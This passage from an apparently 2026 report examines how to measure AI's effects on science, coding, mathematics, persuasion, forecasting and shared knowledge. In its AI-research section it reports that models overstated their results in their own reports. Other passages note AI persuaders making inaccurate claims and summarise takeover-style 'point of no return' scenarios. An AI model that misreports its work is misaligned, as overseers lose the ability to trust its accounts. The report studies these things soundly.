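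Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract from the length of its sentences and words. As a measure of quality, they checked whether the paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of peer-reviewed publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

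Good prose used to take effort, and people who wrote carefully had often done careful research. When a model writes the prose, editors lose a quick way to screen papers just as more papers arrive. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on an author's reputation and university, which would undo some of the gains for second-language writers.

### Which subjects scientists choose

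In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a model to recognise papers that used AI and found about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

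To measure breadth, they had another model place each paper at a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers, found the average position of each batch, and calculated

knowledge extent = distance from the average position to the farthest paper in the batch.

The median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and it was smaller in more than 70 per cent of about two hundred sub-fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite each other. AI papers clustered where data were plentiful, and a topic's popularity and funding did little to explain the clustering.

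Hao and colleagues conclude that AI narrows science, but their measure doesn't quite show that. It compares AI papers with other papers when the others still made up more than 99 per cent of the total. Adding a narrow group of papers to a broad one leaves the whole as broad as before. Science narrows only if AI draws researchers away from other subjects, and we can test this by looking for subjects that are losing researchers. The large personal rewards for using AI make such a shift plausible. Most of the AI papers also used older methods, such as image recognition and statistical classifiers, so they are a poor guide to the effects of language models.

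Other evidence points towards more breadth. When Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in 2023, people who came from Bing to one large archive opened books 26 per cent more often than people who came from Google, as Kusumegi and colleagues found. They also opened slightly newer papers with fewer citations. AICHE's note on the study adds one qualification, because the researchers evaluated only citations that they could confirm were real. (AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) mentions a separate project on invented ones.)

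The best comparison comes from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists otherwise work out by slow experiments. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) compared proteins whose shapes were unknown before AlphaFold with proteins whose shapes were already on record. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the second. This may be consistent with Hao and colleagues' findings, since in both cases scientists studied what they had data on, and AlphaFold supplied data on neglected proteins. But Hill and Stein found almost no change in how many protein shapes biologists worked out by experiment, and no sign yet that drug developers were targeting the newly described proteins.

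### Code, releases and downloads

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they are merged into the program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer submitted 21.2 requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

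Some of that rise might have happened anyway. He and colleagues compared developers who took up AI with coworkers in the same month whose use had not changed, and estimated a 1.46-fold gain. Two stricter methods put the effect of adoption at only 14 and 18 per cent, and neither estimate was significant at the 5 per cent level. However, these methods probably understate an effect that grows with practice. Developers also used far more AI over time. Spending on the main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so the AI cost of each pull request rose more than tenfold even while the price of a given level of AI was falling.

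The target gave developers an obvious reason to split one change into two, but He and colleagues found little sign of this. Output rose when each person started using AI, not when the company announced the target, and the median request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Request size is weak evidence, though, because an AI tool can easily pad a change. As He and colleagues acknowledge, none of their checks measures what the added code accomplished.

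According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, coding activity per release more than doubled. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it. The two studies don't conflict, since a company could double its pull requests and release only a little more software.

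Reviewers took on much of the extra work. At He's company, the number of requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share of requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but slower damage could still appear later.

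Public code for AI research shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where at least 17 per cent of recent pull requests involved AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of requests that showed no sign of AI, and that share hardly changed. The typical review rate for AI-assisted requests was 8 percentage points lower, although the gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. Among developers who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30.

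### Open problems solved

Mathematics has the clearest counts of results, because its problems are stated exactly and a program called Lean can check every step of a proof. Even so, the totals for OpenAI's October release differ widely depending on what one counts.

| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems the model attempted | about 4,000 |
| Papers released | 722 |
| Problems the papers address | 372 |
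| Problems fully solved | about 234 |
| Problems with a complete Lean proof | about 156 |

There are more than four times as many papers as complete Lean proofs. The model made progress on special cases of most of the 138 or so problems it did not fully solve, and a simple count must either leave out this progress or treat it as full solutions. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 in the first few days, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics.

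When a later result overtakes an earlier one, whether to count them as one result or two is also a matter of convention. The release included a 199-page proof that brought mathematicians much closer to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spaced. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis itself, working with the company's internal models.

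djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, avoided some of these problems by starting from a list of questions instead of a list of answers. The list ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. On these figures the pace rose about seventyfold or more, while American productivity grew no faster over the year than its average since 2019.

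djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples to false conjectures made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's release was also about a fifth.

The ranking measures attention, which only partly reflects importance. A problem in a large field gets more mentions than an equally deep one in a small field, and some conjectures get mentions mainly because other papers assume them. Counting papers written after a solution would also favour solved problems, because a solution attracts discussion. More fundamentally, a list of named problems leaves out everything mathematicians do besides answering old questions, such as inventing definitions, building theories and finding questions worth asking.

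AI's measured progress in mathematics depends on which ranking of problems is used. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranked problems by having language models compare them in pairs and judge which mattered more. OpenAI's release included proofs for 90 of the 500. But a model may rank a problem highly for some of the same reasons that make the problem suitable for a model to solve, so it would be better if the judges and solvers were different.

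The supply of problems also limits this measure. At the pace of those six months, the remaining 68 would run out in about thirteen months, and the count would then fall to zero even if AI kept improving. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that good open problems are becoming scarce. Unsolved questions are easy to invent, such as what a very distant digit of pi is, but answering most of them would teach us nothing.

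Counting may make the shortage worse. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls a published list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field", since anyone can now paste a problem into a chatbot. If mathematicians respond by keeping their best questions to themselves, the published lists will get shorter and their problems easier, and later counts will not be comparable with those from 2025.

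Adamczewski and Bloom repeat Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, so the public cannot calculate a success rate. Tao also objects that companies rarely reveal costs, human help, or how much of a solution was already in the literature. A fixed test such as theirs, with a set list of problems and a set budget, addresses most of these complaints, except the one about the literature. Its main value will come from running later models on the same 68 problems.

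### A large change in knowledge with no price

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A computer must set each of *n* variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, so each new variable doubles the work. Computer scientists had found faster methods, but the hypothesis was that the time must still grow exponentially, at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* greater than zero.

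In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a proof checked in Lean, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In 2^o(n), the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, the number of variables. If the exponent were about *n*/log₂ *n*, for example, a problem with 1,024 variables would take about 2¹⁰² steps instead of 2¹⁰²⁴, which is still far too many for any computer.

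Nobody sells the algorithm, so it adds nothing directly to GDP, and a survey of chatbot users would not pick it up either. Yet it changed what computer scientists have reason to believe. Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, which was also refuted. Those proofs are still correct as "if" statements, but they no longer give any reason to think the problems are hard. A count of new results would include the refutation but miss the conclusions that lost their support. Counting the published conclusions that experts had to revise would better measure the refutation's effect, and citation records would make this feasible.

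The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related argument in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's earlier October results, but expected mathematicians who understood the ideas to find some. On this view, the economic value would come later, as spillovers. Aaronson gives no date, but his claim suggests tracking whether people read and reuse the proofs, because a result that nobody understands has few ways to spread unless AI applies it too.

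### Careers and credit

Italian science professors' pay rose after printing arrived, but early signs from mathematics suggest worsening prospects for early-career researchers. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff report answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Nearly all of them answered before OpenAI's release of 6 October, so that release can't explain the result.

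With a random sample of that size, the true figure would probably be within 6 points of 70%. But worried people may have been more likely to answer, and some who expect to leave may stay. Data on hiring and pay would be stronger evidence. Hao and colleagues found that natural-science teams using AI had two junior members on average, compared with nearly three on other teams. Junior scientists who used AI were more likely to become project leaders, and did so 1.4 years sooner. AI may therefore reduce the number of junior places while improving the prospects of the juniors who remain.

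Credit has become harder to assign. In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to prove, in 88 hours, that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force.

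A printed date was good evidence of priority in Galileo's time, but it does not settle this dispute, which is partly about what a company's staff and model had seen. Outsiders cannot inspect the records. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, asks what should count as an AI discovery when so much human research came before it. Any estimate of AI's share of new results depends on the answer.

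Even undisputed proofs draw on human work that a count of results doesn't show. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that were very far apart. This is what a technology for combining ideas should do. But if the credit goes only to whoever runs the model, mathematicians will have less reason to develop and publish such techniques.

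The tally also leaves out the work of checking results. In their *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, mathematicians objected to a Caltech event at which participants would use $2 million of AI credits on open problems. They complained that companies take the prestige while mathematicians verify, explain and sometimes discredit the results without pay. Lean reduces the work of verifying results but not of explaining them.

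### AI research itself

AI research is probably the most important kind of knowledge production to measure, because if AI speeds it up, everything else AI does will speed up too. Two recent assessments seem to disagree. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

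Epoch AI, a research group, reported a less impressive result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method.

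These findings are compatible because METR estimated how fast a company moves when its staff use AI, while Epoch AI tested whether AI could come up with a particular kind of idea on its own. Suppose that half of the time needed to improve a model went into work that AI can now do almost instantly. The company would move about twice as fast even if people still came up with all the new ideas. If AI also began to supply the ideas, the pace could rise much further, so Epoch AI's test may give a warning that METR's average would not.

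Both measures have serious weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Epoch AI's method is public, but each task works only until a description of the answer enters the models' training data. The models also overstated their results in their reports, so anyone relying on those reports to count successes would have overcounted.

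### How the measures do on the four tests

The table applies the tests from the start of the report and adds the easiest way to inflate each measure.

| Measure | Moves more where people use AI | Moves early | Visible at the time | Avoids false alarms | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per solved problem | No comparison yet | Yes | Only if companies publish failures | Poorly | Leave out failed attempts |
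| Papers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Poorly | Split one study into several |
| Breadth of subjects | Yes, but cause unclear | Not known | Yes | Not known | Add unusual topics to abstracts |
| Pull requests | Yes | Yes | Inside the firm | Poorly | Split or pad changes |
| Releases and downloads | Yes | Less so | Yes | Better | Release trivial updates, download automatically |
| Listed problems solved | Not yet tested by field | Yes | Yes | Well | Choose easy lists after the fact |
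| Young researchers' expectations | Not yet tested by field | Yes | Only if someone asks | Poorly | Survey the most worried |
| Pace of AI research | No comparison company | Yes | To insiders | Not known | Pick favourable tasks, withhold data |
| Fixed tests of invention | Yes, between models | Yes | Yes | Well | Train on the answers |

Counts of products give the most false alarms because almost anything that makes writing or coding easier will raise them. They are also the easiest to inflate, especially when an employer rewards high counts. Releases and downloads are somewhat better measures because a user has to want the software, though a company can fake that demand too.

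The count of listed problems has the best record. It never passed four a year between 1992 and 2025, although mathematicians gained the web, far faster computers and online archives, and then it jumped in 2026. The jump is good evidence that something unusual happened that year, but there is reason not to rely on this measure alone, because the web brought great changes in the earlier period without raising the count.

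## AI and what societies collectively believe

Researchers use the term collective epistemics for how well a society as a whole forms, shares, checks and corrects its beliefs. AI could change this a great deal without changing economic output, as printing did when it helped spread the Reformation. No one can check everything a society believes the way a computer checks a proof, but researchers can measure several parts of collective epistemics separately.

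| Part | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of beliefs | Scores on factual questions, and on forecasts of events that later happen or don't |
| Diversity of views and sources | How alike people's writing and opinions are, and how many sources they read |
| Speed of correction | How long a false claim circulates before someone corrects it, and how many believers see the correction |
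| Trust | Whom people say they believe, compared with how reliable those sources are |
| Upkeep of shared knowledge | New questions, answers and edits on public sites such as Wikipedia |

### Why better-informed people can make a worse-informed group

Suppose that 101 people vote on whether a drug is safe, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right. Most mistakes cancel out, so the majority is right 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose some voters start following a chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time.

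| People who follow the chatbot | Average person is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 20 | 64% | 87% |
| 51 | 70% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

Everyone who follows the chatbot becomes more accurate, but when it is wrong, they are all wrong. If they split evenly between five chatbots that made independent mistakes, each person would still be right 80 per cent of the time and the majority would be right 94 per cent of the time. The example overstates the loss, because real voters already share some mistakes through common sources such as newspapers.

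*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which people learn less about at least one aspect of the world when one global AI system replaces specialised local ones. Using several AI models may not prevent this. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026), groups of varied AI agents discussed test questions. Their accuracy rose by only 0.5 points on one test and 2 points on another, and they kept about a third of their initial diversity. Groups did best when the most competent agents had the most influence. Results from AI agents are only weak evidence about people.

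### Persuasion

Conversations with AI shift political opinions by easily measured amounts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and 36 to 42 per cent of its effect remained a month later.

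Tailoring AI's arguments to each person, which many people had feared, added only 0.4 points to their persuasive effect when models were given personal information. An instruction to use facts and evidence worked better. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive, but it also made some models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

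Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive settings. A model would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The average model made 5.6, with 16 per cent inaccurate. Listeners would therefore hear about three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

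*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. The strongest group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said did not significantly improve their results. The gap closed only when the AI had to match the debaters' message length and writing speed. This cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, which suggests that its advantage came from how much information it could provide.

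AI also affected what people did. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. One conversation therefore changes little in the long run, but many people talk to chatbots every week, and regular conversations might have a larger lasting effect.

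More worryingly, listeners could hardly tell when a persuader was saying false things. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. If listeners can't filter out false claims, the accuracy of what they hear depends on the companies that build the models. Those companies can also decide which positions a model will argue for, a kind of control the Catholic Church sought over printers when it banned books.

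AI can also persuade people to give up false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described the evidence that convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo answered it over three rounds of conversation. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. It may have lasted longer than the political effects because the model responded to each person's reasons, or because facts are easier to settle than policy preferences. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

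### Similar ideas and fewer sources

Farrell and colleagues suggested that AI might make culture more uniform, and small experiments support this. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better, especially when the writers were less creative. But those stories were also more alike, so each writer gained while the group lost variety, as with the 101 voters.

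*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a similar result for essays. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT wrote much more similar essays and had trouble recalling their own arguments. This laboratory study was small and short, so it shows little about the effects of using AI for years.

AI's vocabulary has also entered speech. Yakura and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, speakers in academic talks on YouTube made more use of words it favours, such as "delve". This is weak evidence that ideas are converging, because some speakers may have read from scripts that AI had edited, and people can use the same words to disagree.

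People may also visit fewer original sources. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of Google searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15 per cent of searches that did not. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1 per cent of searches that showed one. The summaries probably caused part of the difference in clicks on ordinary results, but the two groups of searches also differed because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than others.

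By contrast, when Kusumegi and colleagues compared Bing with Google, Bing's chatbot seemed to widen what people read. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that designers could build AI agents that notice gaps in what people know and show them material they would not have looked for. That possibility is not yet evidence that AI broadens what most people read.

### Political advertising

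Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 US midterm elections, according to the journalism institute Poynter (cited in Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the ads. The total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies campaigns spent at most about $62,000 in 2024. That seems very low, so some of the increase may come from researchers looking harder for such ads.

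Counts of AI-generated political ads depend heavily on how researchers find them. For *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers, and looked for AI visuals in the ads it was already tracking. It found 33 ads by May and 164 by early September, and warned that this was an undercount. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) puts the total at 220 by mid-October.

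Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI. The true share is probably higher, because searching for disclaimers misses the ads without them. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the missing disclosures.

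None of these figures measures what voters came to believe. A count of ads, like a count of scientific papers, measures only how much people produce. Ads are one-way messages, which were less persuasive than conversations in the 2025 experiments. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes growing evidence that AI ads may even backfire on the candidates who use them.

### Forecasting and fact-checking

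Forecasting provides some of the best evidence that AI could make societies better informed, because events eventually show who was right. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals' lead grew from 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 to 20 in the second quarter of 2025, then fell to 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that they won by 0.26 points that summer, which is easily small enough to be chance. The bots thus closed a 20-point gap in about a year.

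According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, language models were forecasting better than the median member of the public by October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that the best models have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, but its most recent human forecasts are from 2024.

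Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is worth taking seriously. It argues that an AI relying on market prices will move whenever the market moves, even without real news. If traders also rely on AI, the market and the AI could reinforce each other's mistakes.

The Metaculus results partly fit this concern. Averaging many forecasts usually helps when people make different mistakes, but a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. Most of the bots may simply have been bad, though shared mistakes could also have contributed. Accurate forecasts help a society only if people see and believe them.

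AI could also speed up the correction of false claims. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Checking them at ten minutes each would have taken one person nearly 40 years of full-time work. In a sample, the AI's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

This makes fast, cheap checking plausible, but shared errors are a risk here too. OpenAI models made many of the claims and an OpenAI model checked them, so the checker would have missed any mistake that both had learned. A fact-checking service should therefore be tested on claims that AI models tend to get wrong, with its verdicts checked against human judgment or records.

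### The knowledge collapse model

People often add to public knowledge while solving their own problems. A programmer who asks a question on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, also helps the next person with the same problem. If the programmer asks a chatbot instead, nobody else sees the answer.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to the comparison sites. Both experienced users and beginners posted less, so the loss extended beyond easy questions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the decline has continued.

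They also point out that the discussion may have moved to private chats and company wikis. In that case the knowledge still exists, but most people can't use it. Wikipedia has probably changed less. The Wikimedia Foundation estimated in 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study that found people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

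Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model of how such a decline could get much worse. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People gain both when they make an effort to learn. But they make that effort for the sake of their own case, because one person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to matter to them. The decline then happens in four steps:

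1. AI gives people accurate advice about their own case.
2. People gain less from learning, so they learn less.
3. They add less to general knowledge, while the world keeps changing and makes old knowledge out of date.
4. The next generation inherits less general knowledge. It can make less use of what it learns about a particular case, so it has even less reason to learn.

The stock of general knowledge, *X*, measures how precise people's shared beliefs are. It changes according to the formula

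1 / (next *X*) = 1 / (*X* + *L*) + *S*,

where *L* is what people add by learning and *S* is how much the world changes. Suppose that *S* is 0.125. The table shows where the stock settles for different amounts of learning, and how often the shared belief would be close enough to the truth to be useful.

| People add | AI adds | Stock settles at | Shared belief is close enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 95% |
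| 2 | 0 | 3.1 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 4.0 | 95% |

Halving what people add to shared knowledge does little harm, and even cutting it by seven eighths preserves most of the accuracy. Knowledge collapses completely only if each loss keeps discouraging the next generation from learning. In the model, a sudden collapse requires effort to be very sensitive to rewards, with an elasticity above 4, meaning that a 10 per cent fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by at least a third.

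With a lower elasticity, general knowledge declines gradually as AI becomes more accurate. People are better off with a moderately accurate AI than with an extremely accurate one, because beyond some point the loss of general knowledge outweighs the better advice.

Kallel and El Louadi object that no one knows how elastic effort is, and they propose measuring it. However, they define elasticity as how much effort falls when AI becomes more accurate. The model's threshold depends instead on how much effort falls when the reward for learning falls, so an experiment would have to vary that reward. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory schooling and professional exams also make people learn things they might not choose to.

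The model also assumes that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge. I doubt this assumption most. A patient who takes the right antibiotic will usually recover without understanding bacteria, and an AI agent can complete a task that its user does not understand. If advice has some value by itself, people always have some reason to learn about their own case, and general knowledge cannot fall to zero.

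Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That was false in mathematics by 2026, when AI proved many open conjectures. In an extension of the model, they show that any such contribution prevents general knowledge from collapsing completely. But their worry is more plausible in subjects such as local politics, where people can't easily check an AI's answers.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for treating each generation as identical and separate from the next. In reality, generations overlap and older people can pass on what they know. Robbins argues that accounting for this would change the model's main results about stability.

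Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators could make AI advice deliberately less accurate to protect people's reasons to learn. If knowledge had already fallen too far, regulators would first have to stop the advice altogether, which the MIT Stone Center describes as a temporary moratorium. Kallel and El Louadi think this is politically infeasible and prefer better ways of pooling what people learn, which also help in the model. But better pooling would do little to offset the effect of very accurate AI. If the elasticity were 5, the group of people who share knowledge would have to grow about twelvefold to offset each extra unit of AI precision.

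So far the evidence supports only the early steps of the model. People now contribute less to Stack Overflow, but that does not show that general knowledge has fallen. Kallel and El Louadi note that AI has made customer-support staff and professional writers more productive. If people use the time they save to work on harder problems and share what they learn, general knowledge could grow.

### Which measures have a baseline from before 2022

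ChatGPT came out in November 2022. To tell whether AI changed a measure, researchers need to know how it was moving before then.

| Measure | Earliest useful baseline |
|---|---|
| Trust in news media | 1970s |
| Activity on Wikipedia and Stack Overflow | 2000s |
| Similarity of writing and speech | As far back as archives go, because researchers can analyse old texts and recordings today |
| Speed of correction | 2000s, from Wikipedia's edit histories |
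| Accuracy of human forecasters | 2011, when the US government began large forecasting tournaments |
| AI forecasters against professionals | 2024 in the Metaculus series |
| AI-generated campaign ads | 2024, with doubtful coverage |
| Persuasion by AI in conversation | None, although there are older experiments with human canvassers |

Decades of polling on trust in the news media are not enough to identify a modest effect of AI, because trust also changes a lot for other reasons. In the 1970s, about 70 per cent of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they trusted newspapers, television and radio. The figure fell from 36 per cent in 2021 to 28 per cent in 2025, but it had risen by 13 points between 2016 and 2018, before chatbots were common.

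The Stack Overflow study is more convincing because it had both a baseline from before ChatGPT and a comparison with similar sites that ChatGPT affected less. Researchers could use the same method to study how quickly errors are corrected. Wikipedia keeps every version of its articles, so they could measure how long factual errors lasted before and after 2022, and compare languages that chatbots handle well with languages they handle badly.

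## Forecasting: what to predict and what to watch

Many AI forecasts predict output, partly because early writers on the subject defined transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) by its effect on growth. The changes that followed printing showed up late in output, so forecasters should ask whether it is the right measure to forecast for AI.

### Targets based on growth

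Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. World output grows by about 3 per cent a year, so the definition requires growth of about 30 per cent. An economy doubles in 23 years at 3 per cent growth and in less than three years at 30 per cent.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used doubling times to define the speed of "takeoff", the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. He called takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would mean far faster growth than the world economy has ever seen.

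Cotra's definition concerns how fast the economy would grow if everyone adopted AI, so it describes a capability. AI could meet it while regulation or habit kept actual growth at 3 per cent. But nobody can observe that hypothetical growth rate, so a forecast that statisticians can settle has to use actual growth.

In a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff by the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. He preferred this to the number of years between growth of 5 per cent and growth of 30 per cent because bottlenecks might delay the effect on GDP. World output is about $100 trillion a year and workers receive about half of it, so the first milestone corresponds to roughly $10 trillion of work a year. His median estimate for the time between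 the milestones was three years, with a one-in-ten chance of less than four months and a one-in-ten chance of more than 20 years. Davidson concedes that the share of tasks AI could automate is hard to measure.

### Kokotajlo's argument against output

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that the decisive changes may come before output accelerates. The argument has five premises:

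1. What matters most is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It could come well before any visible disaster, for example when a company starts using a dangerous system.
2. Faster growth would be an effect of AI's capabilities. It would follow them after a delay, because firms have to design products, build factories and compete with established rivals.
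3. A point of no return would also be an effect of AI's capabilities, with a delay of its own.
4. The two events may need different capabilities and have different delays, so anyone who expects them to coincide has to explain why.
5. In several plausible scenarios, the point of no return comes first.

Kokotajlo concludes that growth is a poor guide to when the point of no return will come, and that it will probably come before growth accelerates. In one scenario, an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers but cheap enough to guide a political faction. In another, governments keep the best AI for themselves. In a third, persuasive AI damages public debate so badly that societies can no longer agree on how to manage the risks.

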